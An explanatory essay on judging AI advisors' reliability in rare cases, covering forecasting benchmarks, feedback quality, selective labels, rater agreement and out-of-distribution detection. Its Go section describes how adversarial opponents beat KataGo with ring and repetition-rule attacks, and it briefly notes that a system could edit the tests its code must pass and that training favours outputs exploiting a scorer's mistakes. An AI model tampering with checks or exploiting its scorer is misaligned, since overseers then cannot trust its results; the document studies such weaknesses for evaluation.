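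If the judge were perfect, with $G$ and $R_s$ both equal to 1, the second term would disappear and achievement would equal $R_e$, or 0.79. If $R_e$ were only 0.30, the same judge's achievement would be only 0.30, and the judgments would account for 9% of the variation in outcomes.

The table applies the equation to a hypothetical AI advisor, with $C$ set to zero.

| | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | $r_a$ |
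|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human judge, ordinary cases | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| AI advisor, ordinary cases | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| AI advisor, cases where the cues are weak | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| AI advisor, cases where some cues have reversed | −0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

In the last row, the environment is just as predictable as before, but the advisor has learned the wrong weights and does worse than guessing.

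A judge can beat the cap by noticing a valid cue that isn't listed, because $R_e$ measures only how well a weighted sum of the listed cues predicts the outcome. With $R_e$ at 0.30, an otherwise average judge whose $C$ was 0.5 would reach 0.48. A low $R_e$ may therefore mean that the environment is unpredictable or that the researchers left out the useful cues.

### Where an average advantage comes from

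The formulas that beat clinicians in Meehl's 1954 review used only some of the information the clinicians had. The review covered about 20 studies, on outcomes as different as academic success and violence. Kahneman and Klein also describe a review from 2000 by Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 of them, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in 65.

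Kahneman and Klein point out that these studies produced no clear example of a formula using a highly valid cue that clinicians had overlooked. The cues were mostly weak. Formulas are better than clinicians at detecting weak cues, and they apply them the same way every time.

Greater consistency makes judgments much more accurate, even with no new knowledge about the cases. For the average human judge in the table, raising $R_s$ from 0.80 to 1 increases achievement from 0.51 to 0.64. Lewis Goldberg showed the effect in 1970 with 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

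An AI system could be superhuman on average for the same reason, and that kind of advantage says little about a case in which the cues stop applying. Suppose a lender's formula gives weight to ten years of steady income, and then a pandemic closes every restaurant in the city. The formula will treat a waiter's application exactly as it did before, and its consistency is no help to the lender. (A formula also can't use a decisive fact that isn't among its variables.)

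A tester can estimate how much of an AI system's lead over experts comes from consistency by adding Goldberg's formulas, which are fitted to the experts' own judgments, to the comparison. If the AI beats the experts but only ties with the formulas, it probably hasn't learned much that the experts didn't already know about the cases. If it also beats the formulas, it may have found better weights or additional cues, but the tester would still need to check whether those apply to the rare case.

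Formulas can also outperform people when cues are very strong, because people occasionally stop paying attention. Kahneman and Klein give automatic transport systems in airports as an example. This advantage should carry over better to a rare case, as long as the same strong cues are present. But their requirements for using an algorithm at all include a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that conditions will change. A rare case almost by definition lacks the first, and whether it meets the second depends on why it is rare.

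### Three kinds of rarity

Measles illustrates the differences. Before the vaccine, measles epidemics in American states rose through the autumn and winter, peaked and died away. A hypothetical health department in 1962 has a system that has forecast these epidemics accurately for decades.

**A rare case with the usual causes.** One winter the measles epidemic is the largest in thirty years. The disease spreads as it always has, and the epidemic will still slow down when it runs short of people who haven't had measles. The system's record is evidence in this case because whatever made it accurate before still applies. But the system may have learned only the usual range of case counts, not what produces them. The AI weather models that forecast too little heat on record-breaking days had a similar weakness, although much of it came from forecasting averages. The department should check accuracy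 in the largest past epidemics and expect it to be somewhat lower than usual.

**A rare situation may be a new combination of familiar parts.** Suppose that in another winter, a fuel shortage closes the schools just as the epidemic takes off. The system's data include epidemics and school holidays, but never a long closure at that point in the season. How far its record applies depends on whether the effects of the two interact. If the effects simply add up, a system that has learned each one separately can handle both together, but if they interact, it can't learn the size of the interaction from separate cases. For example, nitrates for chest pain and sildenafil (Viagra) are both widely used, but together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. No amount of data on patients who took only one of them would establish this without some knowledge of how the drugs work.

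Human experts are vulnerable here too. Larrick and Feiler describe how chess masters could glance at a board and remember it far better than novices if the position could have come from a real game, but lost this advantage when researchers arranged the pieces at random. Developers can test whether an AI system has the same limitation by holding back whole combinations of features instead of individual cases. They would remove every training case in which two features occur together, keep those with only one of them, and then test the system on cases with both.

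**The regularities themselves can change.** The United States licensed a measles vaccine in March 1963. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tests AI forecasts on measles data and stops at the 1962 season because later seasons partly reflect vaccination. Thirty-five years of accurate forecasts would have given the health department little reason to trust a forecast for 1966. Epidemics were still roughly predictable for someone who knew how many children were vaccinated. But a system that relied on the old relation between autumn and winter cases would have been in, or close to, the situation in the bottom row of the table.

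These situations can be hard to recognize in advance. In early 1964, a small epidemic could have reflected an ordinary quiet year or the first effect of the vaccine, and someone looking only at the case counts might not have been able to tell which. The person relying on the system has to ask what process produces the outcome and whether anything has interfered with that process.

### Human and AI forecasting records

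World events are hard to forecast because their regularities are weak and sometimes change. Tetlock's results, published in 2005, are the classic evidence that long-range political forecasting is close to hopeless even for experts. Kahneman and Klein add that people in such fields often get ample feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Tetlock's later work identified superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year.

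AI systems have recently caught up with, or nearly caught up with, professional forecasters on questions of that sort. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI bots answers the same questions as ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in six tournaments, where zero means the two groups did equally well.

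| Tournament | Bot team's score | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), and four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that a year earlier he thought AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks it is close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboards support his view.

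ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar trend. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the Brier score (lower is better) had improved from 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 to 0.102 for one tested a year later. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern novel, one-off events.

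The parity claim has two weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with a snapshot of those predictions. This is a fair point, though the company has an interest in making it, and it doesn't apply to the Metaculus professionals, who were answering live.

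The other weakness is that forecasters receive the current market price for questions from prediction platforms, so a system could do well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 ForecastBench entrants, counting the superforecaster median as one. None beat the price, once he allowed for the number of tests, and 442 did worse, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close to beating it. If an AI gets most of its accuracy from the price, its score reflects regularities that people have already found, and would be a poor guide to how the AI would do on an unusual question with no market.

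### Long-range and low-probability questions

None of this evidence covers long-range forecasts. The questions in the spring tournament resolved within about five months. According to Metaculus, typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a longer period. It scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions, all resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. But three years is short for a tournament about long-term risks to humanity, and the tournament compared people only with other people.

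Low-probability events, like other rare cases, hardly affect an average score. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives every event in a set a 1% chance, while another gives each 0% and so would advise a government to make no preparations. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. It would take about 1,600 independent events of this kind for the difference between their averages to reach twice its standard error.

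Merrill and colleagues found a case in which the usual scores are misleading. They gave up to 29 AI models the beginning of a series of numbers and asked for a range of possible future values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They scored the whole range with a measure equivalent to summing the Brier score over every possible threshold. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' general capability and the quality of their forecasts, where +1 would mean that the more capable model always did better and −1 that it always did worse.

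Across 1,339 measles seasons in individual states and territories between 1928 and 1962, more capable models tended to make better forecasts two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41, 95% interval −0.69 to −0.03). The more capable models had detected the accelerating growth and extended it too far. Their upper estimates rose with the trend, while their lower ones hardly moved. Simulated epidemics produced the same reversal (−0.62), but when the simulated growth was steady instead of accelerating and ended in a similar crash, the more capable models did better again (+0.61). Influenza forecasts showed no reversal either.

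The researchers also built a benchmark from a strategy game, with yes/no and numerical questions about the same simulated worlds. More capable models did better on the yes/no questions (+0.45) but worse on the numerical questions at the longest horizon (−0.42). Someone who chose an AI advisor by its record on yes/no questions would have picked one of the worse models for estimating how bad an epidemic might get.

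These results have limits. The most capable model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones may do better. The researchers kept reasoning to a minimum on the real-world data, although in the game the reversal was stronger among models that did reason. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the growth was known to have ended, so those results don't show how often forecasts fail in practice. The measles data don't have this problem, but the extra errors there came mainly from routine seasons, and the capable models' high estimates were closer to the truth when an epidemic was large. The measles result is therefore better evidence of poor long-range forecasting than of failure in rare, severe seasons.

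### A limit of the environment or of the forecaster

Poor forecasting doesn't prove that an environment is unpredictable, because a more capable system may find regularities that people miss. This is a strong objection to judging AI systems by what human experts have failed to predict. In the lens model studies, people's matching fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when there were more than three cues, and an AI system can easily keep track of hundreds. The measles experiment also gives the objection some support. When Merrill and colleagues told the models that the numbers described a communicable disease, without naming it, the correlation at twenty weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models they could compare. The epidemics were exactly as predictable as before, so the earlier forecasts were worse because the models hadn't been using what they knew.

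The models didn't always use it even then. They correctly identified episodes of hyperinflation in 46 of 48 tries when asked directly, but naming the episode didn't improve the correlation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it then followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

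Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, expects the next year or two to help show whether humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. If they are, AI systems will level off at or slightly above the human level; otherwise, AI will go far beyond it.

Continued improvement would be convincing evidence that there was more regularity to find, since nobody can beat a real limit for long. Levelling off would be harder to interpret, because AI systems that copy market prices would stop at about the human level whether or not there was more to find, and systems trained on the same data may all miss the same regularity. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports that leading models' contribution beyond the price stayed near zero over two years of ForecastBench rounds, while superforecasters added much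 more. This is weak evidence, because the group is little known and had only one round of human forecasts to use. But it is the right kind of test, and using forecasters who never see the price would improve it.

Disagreement between equally good forecasters is also informative. If an AI and a human have the same Brier score but give different probabilities, the average of their forecasts always scores better than either. For forecasts $a$ and $b$ and outcome $y$,

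$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

If both score 0.085 and their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.0825. So at least some predictability remains that neither is using, though not much in this example. Something similar is probably true of the spring tournament, which used a different scoring rule. The two teams finished nearly level overall, but the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, and the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

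In a simulated world, a tester can measure directly how accurate a forecast can be. The strategy game that Merrill and colleagues used, for example, can be restarted many times from the same position with different random events. If a city falls in 30% of the reruns, the best possible forecast for anyone who sees only that position is 30%, with an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An AI system can't be expected to beat that score, so one that scores much worse has missed something.

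We can't rerun the real world, so the best way to test long-range forecasting is probably to use the past. A developer could train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it about the following twenty years, and compare its answers with what happened and with experts' forecasts from the time. The developer would have to keep later knowledge out of the training text and choose the questions without hindsight, which is hard. If the model clearly beat the experts on questions ten years ahead, that would be good evidence that Tetlock's experts had missed something. Until some system passes a test like this, the possibility that long-range regularities exist is a reason to keep looking for them, but not to assume that a particular AI advisor has found them.

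## Check what feedback the system learned from

Even in a regular environment, an AI system has to learn the regularities from some signal. An AI advisor may learn from hospital records, a reward model from people's opinions of essays, and a Go program from the final score of each game. These signals differ in how often they are wrong and in which cases they are missing.

Feedback on a given type of case needs two separate tests. The validity test checks whether the training signal would have been different if the system had misjudged a case of that type. The coverage test checks how many cases of that type came with any feedback.

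A system can have good coverage of a situation without good feedback about it, or the reverse. A model that learns from ten thousand doctors' opinions about a disease that doctors usually misdiagnose has excellent coverage of that disease but bad feedback. A Go program that has never encountered a certain formation has the opposite problem, because the scores it learns from are always right but none of them concern that formation. More data of the same kind would help the Go program if some of it included the formation, but it would only make the medical model more confident in the doctors' mistake.

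### The physician who spread typhoid

*The Right Track* (Thomas, 1980) retells a story from Thomas's father, an intern at Roosevelt Hospital in New York in 1905. The chief of the medical ward was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever, then the most common disease in the city's hospitals. He went from bed to bed feeling each patient's tongue, and he repeatedly diagnosed typhoid in its earliest stages. A week or so later he would turn out to be right, because he was spreading the disease on his hands.

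By the usual standards his feedback was very good. It arrived within days, it was unambiguous, and there was plenty of it. His predictions even came true. But they would have come true whether or not a tongue reveals anything about typhoid, because touching the patient changed the outcome. To find that out, someone would have had to compare the patients he touched with patients he didn't, or make him wash his hands. More years of practice would only have strengthened his belief in tongues. (This is a family anecdote, and typhoid was so common that he would have been right fairly often anyway.)

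Robin Hogarth used the story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's example of a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether each forecast was right. Hogarth's wicked example is an emergency room physician, who may never hear about sending someone home with the wrong diagnosis because the patient goes to a different hospital next time or recovers anyway.

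### Does the learning match the use?

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later made the idea more precise by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. The paper's running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose job candidates.

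| How the two settings compare | The manager's situation | Kind or wicked |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Learning leaves out part of the use | The company never hired low scorers, so nobody knows how they would have done | Wicked |
| The use is only part of what was learned | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | Wicked |
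| They overlap only partly | The people hired got excellent mentors, which made the test look better than it is | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager judges by appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

The wicked situations go wrong for different reasons. Never seeing low scorers at work is a failure of coverage. The mentors make the feedback less valid, and the typhoid physician had a much worse version of that problem. Judging by appearance is a failure of environment validity, because appearance is a worthless cue. The missing top candidates are probably the least serious problem for an AI system, because a system that learned from the full range of applicants has already covered the ones who still apply. It might still badly misjudge how many of next year's recruits will be excellent.

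A large training set greatly reduces random error. Hogarth and colleagues point out that it often does not correct a systematic mismatch, because the extra cases have the same gap or distortion. They also say it is unclear how someone who knows that cases are missing should correct for them. People tend to assume that the two settings match, partly because that is easier.

However, predictions can be less accurate in a kind environment with a lot of noise than in a mildly wicked one. Change also doesn't make an environment wicked if the learner can work out the pattern of change, as people do with the seasons.

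### Real outcomes

Real outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or a borrower repaid, are useful to learn from because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they often arrive late. A model that predicts whether a hip implant will last twenty years can learn only from implants at least that old, and surgeons may no longer use those designs. Delay is a bigger problem for rare cases because there were few of them to start with, and even fewer have known outcomes.

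Outcomes can also depend on how people act on the prediction. If a lender charges apparently risky borrowers a higher rate, the larger payments will push some of them into default, and those defaults will seem to confirm that they were risky.

Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient who also has asthma straight to intensive care, and most of them do well there. A model trained on survival will learn that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. Every record is correct, and the model's predictions will be accurate as long as the hospital keeps sending these patients to intensive care. If the hospital starts using the model to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma will die. Testing the model's accuracy on old records can't reveal this problem, because the patients with asthma in those records got intensive care.

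Someone relying on a system that learned from real outcomes also has to know how people treated cases of this type while the data accumulated, and whether they will treat this one the same way.

### Selective labels

When a lender refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. The personnel manager has the same gap in feedback about the low scorers.

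At a hypothetical bank, 500 people with no credit history apply for loans. Loan officers interview them all and approve the 50 who impress them most. Two of those 50 (4%) default. The bank records the loans but not the officers' impressions. An AI system trained on those records will learn that people with no credit history default about 4% of the time, which makes them look like good customers. If 30% of the other 450 would have defaulted, the real rate for the whole group is about 27%.

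Testing the system on loans it hasn't seen won't expose the mistake, because the bank has outcomes only for loans its officers approved. The system could easily pass, even if the tester separately checked applicants with no credit history. The rule of three doesn't help either, because the approved applicants aren't typical of everyone who applies.

Selective labels can also make a system too pessimistic. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever turned out badly the first time and so never learn whether that was bad luck. If a bank's first few loans to food trucks fail, it may stop making them and never find out whether food trucks are usually a bad risk. If the first few are repaid by luck, the bank will make more and soon discover the true repayment rate. Mistakenly low estimates therefore last longer than mistakenly high ones. Rare types of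 cases are especially likely to be underestimated this way, because the system judges them on only a few early results.

Rare cases are generally more prone to selective labels. Careful institutions handle unusual cases differently, for example by refusing them or sending them to a specialist elsewhere, so the outcomes end up in another organisation's files or go unrecorded. Records are often thinnest for the cases people were least sure about, which are also the ones they would most like advice on.

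The most reliable remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes on purpose. The bank could lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. If about 30% of such applicants default, the bank could estimate that rate to within about nine percentage points, but it would make around thirty bad loans. Looking up what happened to refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere is cheaper, but the other lender also chose whom to accept, so those borrowers may not be typical of everyone the bank refused. Doctors have less freedom to experiment like this, although a hospital might biopsy a random sample of lumps that look harmless.

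### Answers a machine can check

For some tasks, a computer can check the answer straight away. It can compare a sum with the known result, run a program against a set of tests, verify a formal proof or count the score in a game of Go. This feedback is the same for everyone, and it is self-fulfilling only if the system can tamper with the check, for instance by editing the tests its code has to pass.

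The check may still be narrower than the goal. Suppose the tests for a booking program never include 29 February. Code that crashes on that date will pass, and a model trained on the results will get full credit for writing it. Test writers are most likely to forget rare inputs. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A model can also reach the right number by bad reasoning that happens to work on that problem, and the check will reward the reasoning along with the answer.

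Most questions have no such check. A company might train a model on a million mathematics problems and then ask it whether to settle a lawsuit. The model may well be good at this, since careful reasoning is useful in both, but good feedback on the mathematics isn't evidence that it is. The company needs other evidence that the skill carries over.

### Human ratings

When no machine can check an AI system's answer and the outcome is years away, developers ask people to rate it. Raters can respond within minutes, but they would be rating a retirement plan, for example, long before anyone knows how it worked out. A rater who sees the system's answer first may also adopt it, which makes the system appear to have been right.

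Random errors by raters do little lasting damage. If nine people rate a case independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if a type of case misleads people so that each has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 10% of the time. Adding raters then makes the majority even less likely to be right, and a model trained on their ratings will learn the mistake as if it were correct.

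Agreement with the raters can't reveal this. Take yes/no questions on which the raters are right a fraction $r$ of the time and an AI judge agrees with them a fraction $g$ of the time. The judge's own accuracy $a$ must lie in the range

$$|g + r - 1| \;\le\; a \;\le\; 1 - |g - r|$$

If the raters are right on 95% of ordinary cases and the judge agrees with them on 95%, the judge is right on at least 90%. But if the raters are right on only 20% of some rare type of case and the judge still agrees with them on 95%, the judge is right on between 15% and 25% of those cases. A judge that was always right would agree with the raters on only 20% of them, so anyone scoring judges by agreement would reject it.

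*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), published by the company Forum AI, describes a careful version of this kind of training. The researchers built AI judges to assess how AI models report the news. They interviewed senior experts about how they evaluate answers and turned the interviews into written standards. A second group of experts labelled answers by those standards. The researchers then adjusted each AI judge until its agreement with the labels stopped improving or matched the experts' agreement with one another.

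Two experts' agreement on whether answers were neutral was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, on a measure that combines precision and recall. But every step of this procedure measures agreement with experts, so if the experts share a mistake, the judge will copy it and still score well.

Checking experts against real outcomes may not matter much for neutrality, since it is hard to say what would make an answer neutral other than the considered judgment of informed people. It matters more for the other fields the company hopes to cover. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise. Yet Shanteau listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the professionals who perform badly even with experience. His list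 doesn't rule out skill at particular tasks, but someone should check the experts' record before training an AI judge to imitate them.

The useful test cases are those where the AI judge disagreed with the raters and later evidence, such as an autopsy, settled the question. If the judge was right in 24 of 30 such disagreements, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than the raters' opinions. A tester can do this for a rare type of case too, though finding 30 such disagreements may take years.

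### Ratings by another model

Developers increasingly use one model to rate the outputs of another because it is cheap and nearly instant. A human rater may leave a strange case blank, but a model will usually score it unless its developers trained it to abstain. The resulting data set looks complete, but some of the scores may be little better than guesses, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

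The rating model usually learned its standards from human ratings or from text that people wrote. It can pass on their mistakes and add some of its own. Training also tends to favor outputs that exploit a scorer's mistakes. Goldfarb and colleagues warn that agreement between two models doesn't imply agreement with experts. When they tested assessments of news sources, their own judges agreed with the experts much more than a leading model without the expert standards did. By the argument above, this doesn't prove that the leading model was wrong, but it does show that a developer can't substitute one kind of agreement for the other.

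Self-fulfilling feedback is a particular danger when a model rates a copy of itself or a closely related model, because the two are likely to share blind spots. A similar problem can arise even with perfect scoring if a copy of the system supplies its practice cases.

### Go as a test of coverage

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. The rules never change, and a computer can score every finished game correctly. So when a strong Go program has a serious weakness, neither an irregular environment nor bad feedback can explain it. That makes Go an unusually good test of whether good feedback and enormous practice are enough to make an AI system's judgment reliable.

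KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of the program and could query the copy's network, but in a game it could only make legal moves. The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked that tactic and trained another opponent.

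The second opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It was not a good Go player in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

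For most of each lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the opponent captured the ring of stones.

People can learn the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, amateurs can do it too. The defence is even easier to learn, because the player only has to capture the small enemy group inside the ring before losing the ring.

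KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too few examples to learn how they work, and what it knows about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. A large amount of total practice doesn't prevent this. KataGo's public training run has now produced more than 106 million games, according to the project's website.

### Three attempts to fix it

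If the problem is that the training included too few rings, the obvious remedy is to add more. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this and two other defences.

KataGo's developer had already made the first change. From December 2022, a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) began from positions with rings or similar threats. This reduced the original attack's win rate to 0%. But when Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker against the improved program, its win rate rose back to 92%. The retraining took only 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the new attack was a slight variation on the old one.

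For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every earlier attacker nearly every time, but the final attacker still beat the final KataGo in many games. The training also weakened KataGo, which lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it was trained from when both used the same amount of search.

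The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might have trouble with a ring that stretches across it. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly, but it also lost to rings.

| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
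|---|---|---|
| KataGo after a year of practice with rings | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo five months later | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Not reported | 78% |

Each row has a different attacker, trained for the program in that row. The 92% figure isn't in the table because Tseng and colleagues don't report the amount of search with it.

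The defences provided some protection. The original attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and none of the new attackers in the table did as well at that setting. One newly trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also think a large enough collection of attacks may make full protection possible. In their experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

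These results show that coverage is hard to check. A person sees all the rings as the same problem with the same simple solution, but practice with one kind of ring often didn't help the program with another. KataGo's developer lists some of the ways the rings vary, such as their size, the safety of the group inside and whether there is a second ring inside the first. A tester therefore can't establish coverage by counting training examples of what a human would call one type of case. It is safer to vary the details of a case and check whether the system remains accurate.

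Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier position. The rule hardly ever affects which move is best, and KataGo's developer found that changing it didn't change the network's estimates in the relevant positions. The attacker sets up a shape that is harmless in most games. But when the moves come in a particular order, KataGo gives away two stones, the rule stops it from taking one back, and it loses the game. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo had seen similar shapes reasonably often, and probably learned from them that the shape was safe.

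### Is self-play to blame?

Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent that evaluates positions the same way. If both sides wrongly rate a ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, and no game will expose the mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by elimination and did not train a comparable program in some other way to see whether the weakness disappeared.

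A later experiment suggests that self-play doesn't fully explain the failure. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was convolutional and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The networks then played the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games. Strong human players presumably don't build many such rings either, so a lack of these positions in the training games would explain both failures.

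The mixed network lost only 24% of its games, so the design of the network does matter. But Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against it. The comparable result for KataGo is therefore its 0% loss rate against the original attacker, which didn't predict how it would do against a new one.

KataGo switched to transformer networks for self-play in August 2026, and its developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier networks. The announcements include no results against ring attacks. The project rates its networks by having them play one another, so a network could get the top rating even if it had the same weakness as the others.

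### When nobody is looking for the weakness

There is, however, good evidence that such positions hardly ever arise unless an opponent seeks them out. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their work. If people had watched a million independent ordinary games without seeing such a failure, the rule of three would put its rate below about three in a million.

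That is enough for someone who wants a practice partner or a review of last night's game. It would also be enough for many low-stakes uses of AI systems where the cases come from ordinary life and nobody gains from a wrong answer.

The reply depends on people noticing failures when they happen. In Go, the capture of a huge ring of stones is obvious. When an AI advisor misjudges a rare illness, the patient may seem to have died despite good care, so years without a reported failure are much weaker evidence of reliability in medicine than in Go. Even a low failure rate can matter if the system is used often enough. At three failures per million, a system that answers a million questions a day will fail about three times a day, which is fine for film recommendations but may not be for drug doses.

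The reply fails when somebody profits from mistakes, because a case that was rare during testing can be common a month later. Fraudsters will look for a loan application that a bank's system wrongly approves, and once one of them finds it, others can copy it. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, other players used it to beat several top programs.

There is also some evidence of weaknesses in positions that no attacker designed. Ju and colleagues collected ladders from ordinary games. Ladders are zigzag chases across the board that human players find fairly simple. They tested whether each network's internal representation contained enough information to predict if the fleeing stones would escape. The stones escaped in half of the ladders, so guessing would score 50%. The convolutional network scored 59% and the mixed one 80%. The networks were tested without search and are much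 weaker than KataGo, so the result doesn't mean that top programs misplay ladders. But a network can evidently play a decent game even if its internal representation contains little information about a pattern that comes up naturally.

The rarity of unusual cases matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI advisor, but it doesn't help a doctor who already has an unusual patient. That doctor needs to know whether the advisor learned from similar patients. The danger is probably smaller than it would be against an opponent, because no one picks patients to exploit the advisor's weaknesses. The Go studies don't show how much smaller, because they measured how often an attacker could find a weakness, not how many naturally unusual positions contain one.

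## Detect inputs outside the system's competence

A doctor with an unusual patient would like a warning when the case is beyond the AI advisor's competence. Developers have built many detectors for this, but they often confuse novelty detectors, which pick out inputs unlike the training data, with competence detectors, which pick out inputs on which the system is likely to be wrong.

A system can perform well on novel inputs. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, every image may be sharper than anything in the training data, yet the system may find broken bones as well as before. In contrast, the model misjudged the risk of the pneumonia patients with asthma, even though its training data included plenty of them. Even a perfect novelty detector would have flagged every new X-ray and none of those patients.

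Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer mainly needs to know whether the system is competent to give it, and the input's novelty matters only as evidence about that competence. Most detectors measure neither directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the usual methods measure whether a model's prediction is uncertain or its internal representation is atypical. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that separated cats from dogs in training.

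### Output confidence

A classifier gives each possible answer $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

The simplest detector flags an input if the largest of these probabilities is below a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer runs the system on ordinary cases and picks a value that 95% of them exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5% but doesn't determine how many unusual inputs the detector will catch.

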